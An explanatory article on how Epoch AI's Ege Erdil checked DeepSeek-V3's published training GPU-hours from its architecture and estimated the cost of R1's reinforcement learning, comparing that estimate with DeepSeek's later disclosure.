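# How Epoch AI rebuilt DeepSeek's training compute and costs from its technical reports

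## DeepSeek-V3's design and the figures DeepSeek published

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, free for anyone to download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the design and puts the cost of training at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. R1 roughly matched o1, the American company OpenAI's reasoning model, on published benchmarks, and its release unsettled financial markets. Many commentators doubted that V3 could have cost so little. DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for the step from V3 to R1.

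Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, wrote two posts on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in January 2025. *How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?*, published on 17 January, three days before R1, explains V3's design. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists it among the institute's most popular pieces of the year. In the second post, published on 31 January and focused on R1, Erdil checked the published cost of V3 and estimated the unpublished cost of R1. Both posts appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's newsletter of short, opinionated commentary. Contributors write in their own name, and the institute does not necessarily endorse their views.

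### Units and published figures

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and it processes each token by doing arithmetic with them. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. They count hardware time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest phase, in which the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the developer scores the model's answers and trains it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

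DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 GPUs. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. DeepSeek divided the total by phase as follows.

| Phase | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
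| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension increased the length of text that V3 can handle at once from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Post-training, which taught the model to follow instructions, took less than 0.2 per cent of the GPU-hours. Researchers sometimes mix up the lines of this table. For example, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for pretraining, but that is the total for all three phases.

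DeepSeek calculated the dollar amounts by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, so they are not records of actual spending. They also exclude earlier research and experiments. The pretraining GPU-hours are themselves calculated, by multiplying 14.8 trillion tokens by 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. The table therefore depends on very few independent numbers, and the most important is the 180,000. Whether that number is believable depends on how much arithmetic V3 performs for each token, which is determined by its design.

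### The mixture of experts and the parameter count

V3 is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each token passes through a stack of 61 layers as a vector of 7,168 numbers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. In a "dense" model, every token uses all the parameters of both parts. DeepSeek kept dense feed-forward networks only in the first three layers. In the other 58 it used a mixture of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each MoE layer has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which eight process any given token. A small router scores the token's vector against a learned vector for each routed expert, picks the eight experts with the highest scores,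 and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

Section 4.2 of the technical report and the model's configuration file give all the dimensions needed to count its parameters. Each expert consists of three 2,048 by 7,168 matrices, or 44 million parameters. As a sanity check, Erdil calculated the total for the routed experts, which is about 654 billion (58 × 256 × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168). The same method works for the rest of the model.

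| Component | All parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 653.9 | 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Feed-forward networks of the three dense layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Input embedding and output head | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Routers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 671.0 | 37.6 |

The first column adds up to 671 billion parameters, the total DeepSeek published. The second gives the active parameters, those the model uses to process a given token, which DeepSeek puts at 37 billion. The column's sum is slightly higher because it includes the input embedding, a table in which the model looks up one row per token. Without the embedding, the sum is 36.6 billion. Attention holds under 2 per cent of all the parameters but about 30 per cent of the active ones, so a calculation that included only the experts would be badly wrong.

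This sparsity is the main reason V3 was cheap to train for its size. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives V3's training compute as about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

Erdil's post on the architecture discusses a known failure of routing. An expert that happens to receive more tokens early in training learns more, and so attracts still more tokens, until a few experts process nearly all of them and the remaining parameters are of little use. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty in the training objective that pushes the router towards an even load. But this penalty works against the main objective, because the most balanced choice of experts is often not the best one for predicting the text. Wang and Kantarcioglu also argue on theoretical grounds that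 if the router's average scores are uniform across experts, the standard penalty takes the same value however uneven the actual selections are.

DeepSeek's alternative was to give each routed expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when picking the top eight. During training, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones by a small fixed step. The bias affects only the selection, and the weights on the experts' outputs still come from the original scores. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", though it kept a weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within any single sequence of text.

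The shared expert helps with the same problem. Some knowledge is useful for almost every token, and under balanced routing many experts would each have to learn it. According to a reader's summary of Erdil's post, *1 bookmark for 2025-01-30* (2025), the shared expert lets the model store common information once, while balancing applies only to the specialised experts.

### Multi-head latent attention

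Attention runs in parallel units called heads. For the current token, each head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for every earlier token, and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' value vectors. When a model generates text one token at a time, the earlier keys and values stay the same, so the software stores them in a KV cache. This avoids a lot of recomputation, but the processor has to read the whole cache for every new token, and the cache becomes very large for long texts.

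V3 has 128 attention heads with 128 numbers per head. With full multi-head attention, it would store 2 × 128 × 128 numbers per layer and token. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, that comes to 4 MB per token. A context of 100,000 tokens would need 400 GB, five times the memory of an H800. The common way to reduce this is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads share a single set. Llama 3.1 405B uses grouped-query attention and needs 516 KB per token.

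DeepSeek's own method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), keeps separate keys and values for each head but stores them in compressed form. One matrix reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to a latent vector of 512, which all heads share for both keys and values. Two other matrices can expand this vector into 128 keys and 128 values. The model learns all of these matrices in training, so it learns what information to keep in the 512 numbers.

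The model reorders the multiplication to avoid expanding the latent vectors of all earlier tokens at every step, which would waste much of the gain. If *c* is the latent vector, *U* the matrix that expands it into a key and *q* the query, the score is *q* · (*Uc*), which equals (*U*ᵀ*q*) · *c*. The model can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. Similarly, the matrix that expands the latent vectors into values merges with the matrix that produces the attention output.

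Like most current models, V3 encodes a token's position by rotating its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. That rotation would come between *q* and *U* and prevent the reordering, so DeepSeek put the positional information into a separate key of 64 numbers, shared by all heads, and added its score to the one computed without position. The cache then holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per layer and token. Over 61 layers at two bytes per number, this makes 70,272 bytes per token, the same 70 KB that Zhao and colleagues report. That is a seventh of what Llama 3.1 405B needs and about a fifty-seventh of the cache under full attention.

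Saving memory this way requires extra arithmetic during generation. Each head compares vectors of 576 numbers and averages vectors of 512, instead of using full keys of 192 and values of 128. Over 128 heads and 61 layers, this takes 8.5 million multiply-adds for every earlier token in the context. The active parameters require about 37 billion multiply-adds per generated token, so attention needs as many at roughly 4,400 tokens of context. Erdil estimates this threshold at around 5,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a smaller dense model, he estimates around 50,000, and the same calculation (80 layers, 64 heads, 128 numbers per head) gives 53,000.

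Most language models are memory-bound when they generate long texts, because reading the cache from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Erdil notes that V3 is unusual because arithmetic limits it instead, and Zhao and colleagues write that MLA computations typically dominate in practice, where contexts are long. This matters for any estimate of R1's training because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a huge number of long answers. Pretraining is hardly affected, since the model processes many tokens of a text together and can expand the keys and values once for all of them.

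It is less certain that MLA also makes a model better. The evidence comes from ablations (experiments that change one component and hold the rest fixed) in the mid-2024 DeepSeek-V2 paper, which introduced MLA. DeepSeek first trained three dense models of about 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the model with full attention scored 45.2, against 41.2 with grouped-query attention and 37.9 with multi-query attention. DeepSeek then compared MLA with full attention in two mixture-of-experts models. MLA scored higher on most tests, with 59.0 against 57.5 on MMLU for the larger model. These experiments did not compare MLA directly with grouped-query attention, so its advantage over that method is inferred from results on two different kinds of model.

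Erdil wrote that "it's unclear how much we can trust these results", though he thought MLA might have contributed to V3's quality. Wang and Kantarcioglu are cautious because the compressed matrices can express less than the full ones, which makes it surprising that they would do better. They suspect that the gain comes from the separate positional key, which DeepSeek did not test by itself. That explanation seems reasonable, and an experiment could settle it. The answer would not affect Erdil's cost estimates, which depend on how much arithmetic the model performs, not on how well it scores.

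DeepSeek kept working on the memory problem after MLA. Its later V4 model uses a further form of compressed attention, which Raschka discusses in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*.

### Multi-token prediction

Erdil's post on the architecture also describes how DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens, where most language models learn to predict only the next one. DeepSeek added a transformer layer that takes the main model's final vector, combines it with the next token and predicts the token after that. During training, this gives the model more to learn from at each position. When the model generates text, the extra prediction serves as a draft that the main model checks on its next pass, and a correct draft adds a token with little extra computation. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of the drafts pass and that generation runs 1.8 times as fast.

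Wang and Kantarcioglu object that DeepSeek tested the benefit of this technique without accounting for the training time it adds. Based on the dimensions above, the added time should be modest. The extra layer, the matrix that feeds it and a second use of the output head involve about 1.6 billion parameters per token, or about 4 per cent of V3's 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's count does not include them, so an estimate of V3's training compute based on that count will be slightly low.

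## Checking the pretraining run: operations, GPU-hours and utilisation

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, describes two common ways to estimate how much arithmetic went into training a model. One is to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training text. The other is to multiply the hardware time by the chips' peak speed and by the share of that speed a large run typically reaches, about 30 to 50 per cent. DeepSeek published enough for both, so Erdil could count V3's operations, divide them by the GPU-hours, and check whether the resulting speed per GPU was believable.

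### Counting the operations

Training a transformer takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model reads a token and predicts the next one, the processor multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to correct the parameters, and it needs two further multiplications of the same size for every matrix. One gives the effect of the parameters on the error. The other gives the effect of the matrix's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own corrections. Together they add 4 FLOP. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide for users of Google's JAX programming library, sets out the derivation. In a mixture of experts only the active parameters count, so pretraining V3 took

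6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which Erdil rounded to 3 × 10²⁴ in his second post for Epoch AI. Anyone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get a figure 18 times as high, and would conclude that DeepSeek's GPUs had run at three times their maximum speed.

The rule covers only multiplications by parameters. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and scores by values, and this work grows with the length of the text. V3's pretraining used sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek packed documents together and let tokens attend across the boundaries, so each token in a full sequence had on average about 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to. For each earlier token, an attention head does 192 multiply-adds to compute the score and 128 to average the values. Over 128 heads and 61 layers, that is 5.1 billion multiply-adds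 per token, or 10.2 billion FLOP. With the backward pass, the total is about 31 billion FLOP per token.

The parameters contribute 220 billion FLOP per token (6 × 36.6 billion, excluding the input embedding). This brings the total to 250 billion, the figure Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth more than the simple rule gives. Including the extra layer for multi-token prediction would add another 10 billion FLOP per token.

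In *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, Press (2025) calculated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a different method. He put V3's width and depth into a formula for a standard dense transformer, which gives about 38 billion parameters, close to the true active count. He used the total of 671 billion parameters only to estimate the amount of training text. The "Chinchilla rule" of about 20 tokens per parameter gives 13.4 trillion tokens, not far from DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion.

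The close match with Press's total depends on two of his choices, which partly cancel. He counts a multiply-add as one operation, where chip makers count two, and he assumes that most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. With two FLOP per multiply-add and sequences of 4,096 tokens, his formula also gives 3.7 × 10²⁴. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it adds little evidence about the inputs, which Press also took from DeepSeek.

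### Utilisation and its denominators

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of operations that training needs, divided by what the processors could have done at peak speed in the same time. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, write it as

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second.

DeepSeek's 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining equal 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that gives 343 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOPS) per GPU. Erdil divided this rate by a peak of 1,500 TFLOPS to get a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of about 23 per cent.

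The H800's peak speed depends on the number format and the version of the chip. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers (FP8) as with 16-bit numbers (BF16), and DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8. Erdil assumed the PCIe version, a card that plugs into a standard server slot. Lenovo Press lists its FP8 peak as 3,026 TFLOPS, but that figure applies to a special mode for matrices in which half the numbers are zero. For ordinary matrices, the peak is 1,513 TFLOPS.

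Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek uses the SXM version, a faster module that sits directly on the server's board. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 SXM implies ordinary peaks of 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8 and 989 in BF16. The H800 has slower links and slower 64-bit arithmetic than the H100, but neither difference affects these peaks.

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues give DeepSeek's own utilisation figure of 385 TFLOPS per GPU, or 38.9 per cent of the BF16 peak. Dividing 385 by 0.389 gives a peak of 989 TFLOPS, which confirms the SXM version. Their higher figure, 43.7 per cent, also counts attention scores between each token and the later tokens in its sequence. A language model doesn't use those scores, but some training software counts them by convention. All of these percentages follow from one training speed, about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU.

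| Calculation | FLOP per token (billions) | Peak (TFLOPS) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil: PCIe, FP8 | 222 | 1,500 | 23% |
| Erdil's count with SXM, FP8 | 222 | 1,979 | 17% |
| Erdil's count with SXM, BF16 | 222 | 989 | 35% |
| DeepSeek, causal attention | 250 | 989 | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek, full attention matrix | 280 | 989 | 43.7% |

The training speed also matches the December 2024 cost table. Zhao and colleagues report 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 GPUs, which again works out to about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. They published this figure to compare two network layouts, not to establish V3's cost, but it still comes from DeepSeek.

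No single peak is right for a run that mixes formats. DeepSeek kept the attention scores, the output head and the routers in higher precision, and these make up about 15 per cent of the operations. Measuring each operation against the peak for its own format, with BF16 for this 15 per cent, gives a combined peak of about 1,730 TFLOPS and a utilisation of 22 per cent. Erdil's 23 per cent is close to this partly by luck, because he assumed the slower card, which raised his figure, and left out attention, which lowered it.

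### Moving tokens between experts

Erdil found 23 per cent unspectacular and looked for the reason in the network. DeepSeek spread the 256 routed experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, or nodes, with four experts on each GPU. Most of the experts that a token needs are therefore on other GPUs, and its vector has to travel to them and back in each of the 58 MoE layers. If the system sends 7,168 numbers to eight experts at 16 bits per number, the outward trip in the forward pass alone requires

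2 bytes × 8 × 7,168 × 58 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 10²⁰ bytes.

GPUs in the same node exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Between nodes, the data goes over InfiniBand, a slower network that gives each GPU about 50 GB per second. Erdil pessimistically assumed that all the data goes over InfiniBand. At that speed, 2,048 GPUs need 11 days and 7 hours to send 10²⁰ bytes. The results also have to come back from the experts, and the backward pass repeats both trips. Four trips of this size take 45 days. Erdil allowed more time for the return trips and thought the total could easily exceed the run's 55 days.

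DeepSeek designed V3 to avoid most of this traffic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the router sends each token to experts on at most four nodes. The system sends the token's vector once to each of those nodes over InfiniBand, then distributes it to the right GPUs inside the node over NVLink, which is about three times as fast. DeepSeek also sends the vectors out in FP8, which uses one byte per number, though the results come back in BF16.

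Sending four copies instead of eight, at one byte per number instead of two, reduces Erdil's 10²⁰ bytes to 2.5 × 10¹⁹ and the transfer time from 11 days to 2.8. The return trip takes 5.6 days because it uses two bytes per number. Including the backward pass doubles the total to about 17 days. The total rises to 21 days at 40 GB per second, which Zhao and colleagues consider a realistic speed for InfiniBand.

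This is a lower bound because it ignores delays inside each node and uneven traffic. DeepSeek reports that communication takes roughly as long as computation. If the GPUs had done the two one after the other, the run would have taken far longer.

DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, overlaps computation with communication by pairing the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another. A GPU can then compute on one batch while the other's vectors are in transit. Nvidia's engineers measured the effect of a similar schedule on V3's architecture in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). On H100s, communication between experts took 30 to 40 per cent of each training step without overlap, even with DeepSeek's published communication software. With overlap, it took less than 5 per cent.

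Network transfers slow the run down even when overlap means the GPUs hardly ever wait for data, because managing the transfers uses part of each GPU. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU for this, or 15 per cent. In Nvidia's tests, reserving 20 units made the matrix multiplications about 20 per cent less efficient.

### Why the run was not cheaper

Given the low utilisation, Erdil wrote that the real mystery was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". The utilisation looks low largely because it is measured against the FP8 peak. Against the BF16 peak, V3's utilisation is 35 to 39 per cent, which is within the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs.

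V3's utilisation also compares well with that of a recent mixture-of-experts model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, calculated in almost the same way as V3's 35 per cent. The comparison is rough because the chips differ, but V3's utilisation was clearly not poor for a mixture-of-experts model.

The FP8 peak would be a fair target only if 8-bit arithmetic could double the speed of the whole run. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* suggests the gain is much smaller. On Nvidia's later GB200 chips, V3's architecture reached 1,048 TFLOPS in an 8-bit format and 857 in BF16, a gain of 22 per cent. Matrix multiplications take up less than half of the execution time for V3, compared with about 70 per cent for the dense Llama 3 405B, and faster arithmetic does little to speed up the rest. The multiplications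 are also small, because each expert handles around 128 tokens at a time and the chip needs thousands to approach its peak.

FP8 also creates extra work on the H800. The chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, so DeepSeek had to move the partial sums to more precise but slower units after every 128 products. Some GPUs also sit idle at the start and end of each training step, because DeepSeek divided V3's layers among groups of GPUs that work in sequence. In the timings that Zhao and colleagues published, this waiting takes 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds per step.

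The best evidence that DeepSeek did not waste much GPU time is a benchmark by Nvidia's engineers. More than a year after V3's release, they ran its architecture in FP8 on 1,024 H100s, which have faster links than the H800. They reached 368 TFLOPS and 1,412 tokens per second per GPU, about 8 per cent slower than DeepSeek. (These two numbers imply 261 billion FLOP per token, matching the count above with the multi-token prediction layer included.) Nvidia expects to improve on this result, but it had not yet matched DeepSeek's speed on its own chips, so V3's training was inefficient only by comparison with a theoretical peak.

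### How large an error would show

If a company understates its GPU-hours, each GPU appears to have run faster than it did. With a quarter of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek published, V3's training would imply about 1,540 TFLOPS per GPU, or 78 per cent of the FP8 peak, which is hard to believe for any large run. With half the GPU-hours, it would imply 39 per cent, which a reader using Erdil's yardstick might well have accepted, so the test could miss an understatement of that size.

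Erdil's calculation shows that DeepSeek's published GPU-hour figure was achievable, but the true number could still have been higher. If V3 had needed twice as many GPU-hours, its utilisation would have been about 19 per cent of the BF16 peak, close to Beam's. Erdil concluded only that he saw no evidence that the company was underreporting.

Nvidia's benchmark narrows the margin considerably. At its speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9 per cent more than DeepSeek published. The benchmark is not fully independent, because it relies on DeepSeek's communication software. It also forces the router to spread tokens evenly, which a real training run only approximates. Even so, it makes it unlikely that DeepSeek greatly understated the GPU-hours per token.

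DeepSeek calculated its GPU-hours from a steady speed, so the total doesn't include time lost to restarts after hardware faults. For Beam, the slow period after restarts reduced average utilisation from 21 to 18 per cent. A similar loss would have added about a sixth to V3's GPU-hours. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, which removes one common cause of lost time.

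The token count is the most important number that outsiders have to take on trust. It can't be checked using utilisation, because the count cancels out. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens, the operations and the GPU-hours would both have roughly doubled, leaving utilisation the same. But anyone can check the number of parameters against the released model.

Erdil accepted the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens because it is in line with other models of this scale. Some people thought V3 was too good for its training compute, since Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and does significantly worse on benchmarks. Erdil attributes the difference to DeepSeek's better architecture and perhaps better data. This is plausible, as Llama 3 70B has neither a mixture of experts nor MLA, but without the training data outsiders cannot measure how much the architecture and the data each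 contributed.

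## Estimating the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, and the later disclosure

Erdil had a published GPU-hour figure to check for V3's pretraining, but nothing similar for R1. DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025 described how the company trained the model but gave no cost, so in his second post for Epoch AI he estimated one from the description, filling in the missing inputs himself. That September, *Nature* published an expanded version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which included those inputs and the cost. His estimate could then be tested against the developer's own numbers, which outsiders can rarely do.

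### The GRPO loop

DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. In the first and most expensive stage, it applied RL directly to V3's pretrained base model to produce an intermediate model, R1-Zero. This stage used the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in DeepSeekMath, an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning.

In each round, the model writes a group of answers to every question in a batch. A program scores the answers by fixed rules. For a maths problem it compares the final result with the known one and gives 1 or 0, and for a programming problem it runs tests. The score also depends on whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. The software then turns each answer's reward *r* into an advantage *A*, which measures how good the answer is compared with the rest of its group:

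*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same reward and the question provides no training signal. Erdil considers V3's quality essential to R1 because a strong base model gets some answers right from the start.

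For each answer, the training objective is

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*) − *βD*.

*ρ* is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Clipping *ρ* to a narrow range removes the incentive to change that probability by much in a single round. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

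Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual alternative to GRPO, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is normally about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, so an estimate of R1's cost doesn't need to include a second network.

### The cost formula

Erdil's formula multiplies the number of tokens in all the answers by the active parameters and by the FLOP per parameter:

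compute = *N* × *B* × *G* × *L* × 37 billion × 8 + *N* × (*K* − 1) × *B* × *G* × *L* × 37 billion × 6.

*N* is the number of rounds, *B* the number of questions per round, *G* the number of answers per question, and *L* the mean length of an answer in tokens. *K* is the number of times the model trains on each set of answers. The first line covers generating the answers and training on them once. The second covers any repeat training, at the standard 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

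The 8 FLOP in the first term include the extra arithmetic that MLA requires during generation. At around 4,000 tokens of context, this roughly doubles the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter to 4. The backward pass adds its usual 4, since MLA adds hardly any arithmetic during training.

Treating 4,000 tokens as the typical context is an approximation. In an answer of exactly 4,000 tokens, the average token has only 2,000 before it. But if answer lengths vary widely, the average context across all answers can easily reach 4,000, because long answers contribute more tokens and those tokens have far more context.

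Erdil's figure of 8 FLOP per parameter has a larger omission, because it includes only one forward pass, the one that generates the answer. Guo and colleagues describe separate software modules for generating answers, running the reference copy and training, and each module's models are removed from GPU memory when it finishes. The reference copy must process every answer, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The training module must also repeat the forward pass before the backward pass, which takes another 2. The full count is therefore closer to 12 than 8.

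### From the inputs to $1 million

Erdil took two of his inputs from graphs in the January paper, which showed about 8,000 training steps and a mean answer length of about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the batch size. He borrowed it from DeepSeekMath, where by his reading DeepSeek had used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each and trained on each answer once. With *K* = 1, the second term of the formula disappears and *N* is 8,000. The number of tokens is then

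8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion.

At 8 FLOP for each of 37 billion parameters, this comes to 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Erdil gives 6.1 × 10²³, about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. He assumed that RL used the GPUs as efficiently as pretraining had, at 23 per cent of the 1,500 TFLOPS he took as their peak. That implies about 490,000 GPU-hours, or about $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

He called the batch size "the biggest source of uncertainty in my calculation". He wrote that DeepSeek could plausibly have used batches of 512 questions, in which case all his figures would be too high by a factor of two.

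The other weak point was utilisation. For RL to cost as much as pretraining, utilisation would have had to be five times lower, at around 5 per cent. Erdil thought this unrealistic and tested it in two ways.

He first estimated how long the run would take. A model writes each answer one token at a time, and each round has to wait for the previous one, so 8,000 rounds of 4,000 tokens make 32 million tokens in sequence. DeepSeek's public service generated about 50 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, the run would take seven to eight days, short enough that the time should not have been a problem.

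Erdil's second check used DeepSeek's prices. The company normally charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, but a discount at the time lowered that to about $0.30. Two trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million at the normal price and $600,000 at the discounted one. He treated the normal price as an upper limit on what generation cost DeepSeek. The $600,000 figure, plus an allowance for the backward pass, was close to his estimate of $1 million.

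After training R1-Zero, DeepSeek began R1 by fine-tuning V3's base model on a few thousand worked examples, some of them cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, and then ran RL again. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. Erdil estimated this fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining text, and ignored its cost. DeepSeek later gave an average of 5,355 tokens per example, or 4.3 billion in all, so he was right to ignore it. His account leaves out a final round of RL, which covered general requests as well as reasoning.

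If the second RL stage had cost as much as the first, the total would have been $2 million. Erdil kept his estimate of the total at $1 million because the second stage might have been cheaper and his batch size might have been too large. He thought he was "about equally likely to be wrong in either direction".

### What DeepSeek disclosed

The supplementary material to the *Nature* version gave R1's training cost for the first time, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Producing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours and the rest of R1's training 41,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. It excludes V3's pretraining and, because it counts only H800 hours, preliminary experiments with a smaller model on older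 A100 GPUs.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each. It trained on every answer once, as Erdil had assumed.

The mean answer length over the whole run is less certain. Erdil read the January graph as showing an average of 4,000 tokens, with answers reaching about 8,000 by the end. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and answers became much longer, so 4,000 is probably too low an average for the full 10,400 steps. If the first 8,200 steps averaged 4,000 tokens, the last 2,200 would have to average about 23,000 to bring the overall mean to 8,000, so 8,000 seems a generous upper limit.

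The table compares the two sets of figures. Some entries are calculated from published figures by simple arithmetic. In a row marked "calculated from DeepSeek's figures" or "calculated from Erdil's figures", only the entry in that source's column is calculated.

| R1-Zero | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
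| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total (calculated) | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens generated (calculated from DeepSeek's figures) | 2 trillion | 21–43 billion |
| FLOP, at 8 per parameter and token (calculated from DeepSeek's figures) | 6.1 × 10²³ | 0.6–1.3 × 10²² |
| GPU-hours (calculated from Erdil's figures) | 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Share of a 1,500 TFLOPS peak (calculated from DeepSeek's figures) | 23% | 1.2–2.3% |
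| Cost of R1-Zero | $1 million | $202,000 |
| Cost of all training after V3 | $1 million | $294,000 |

Erdil assumed about 100 times too many answers. He had allowed for his batch size being off by a factor of two, but the actual batch was 128 times smaller than he assumed, and the longer run offset only a little of the difference. His cost estimate was still only 5 times too high for R1-Zero and 3.4 times too high for all of R1's added training.

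He also overestimated the GPUs' efficiency by a factor of 10 to 20, which offset most of the first error. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, he overestimated the operations by a factor of 98 and the utilisation by a factor of 20, so his estimate of GPU time was about 5 times too high (98 ÷ 20). A longer average would change both factors equally, leaving the net error the same.

If Erdil had used the correct batch size and number of steps but kept his original utilisation figure, he would have estimated only $10,000 to $20,000 for R1-Zero, which is less accurate than his actual estimate. His errors partly offset each other in the dollar figure, but his figures for tokens and FLOP were much further off.

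Even with the additional forward passes and the extra compute for attention at longer contexts included, utilisation is roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the same peak, still below his "unrealistic" 5 per cent.

The batch error may have come from a difference in terminology. In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues use "training batch size" for the number of answers per step, which is 512, not the number of questions. If the 1,024 in DeepSeekMath was also the number of answers, then at 64 answers per question, each step would have only 16 questions. The total over 8,000 steps would be 8.2 million answers, not far from the actual 5.3 million.

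DeepSeek describes the 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes through its training questions, which implies about 208,000 questions, but its paper lists only about 80,000 for reasoning. R1-Zero may have used a different set. The discrepancy does not affect the GPU-hours, which are calculated from the number of GPUs and the length of the run.

### Why the checks missed the error

The price check used the same 2 trillion tokens as the original estimate, so any error in the batch size would have affected both results equally. Their agreement was therefore no evidence that the batch size was right. At the normal price, 21 to 43 billion tokens would cost $23,000 to $47,000, far below the $202,000 that R1-Zero cost. DeepSeek's price reflected a commercial service's ability to fill its GPUs with requests from many users at once, whereas an RL run has to wait for the model to finish generating its answers.

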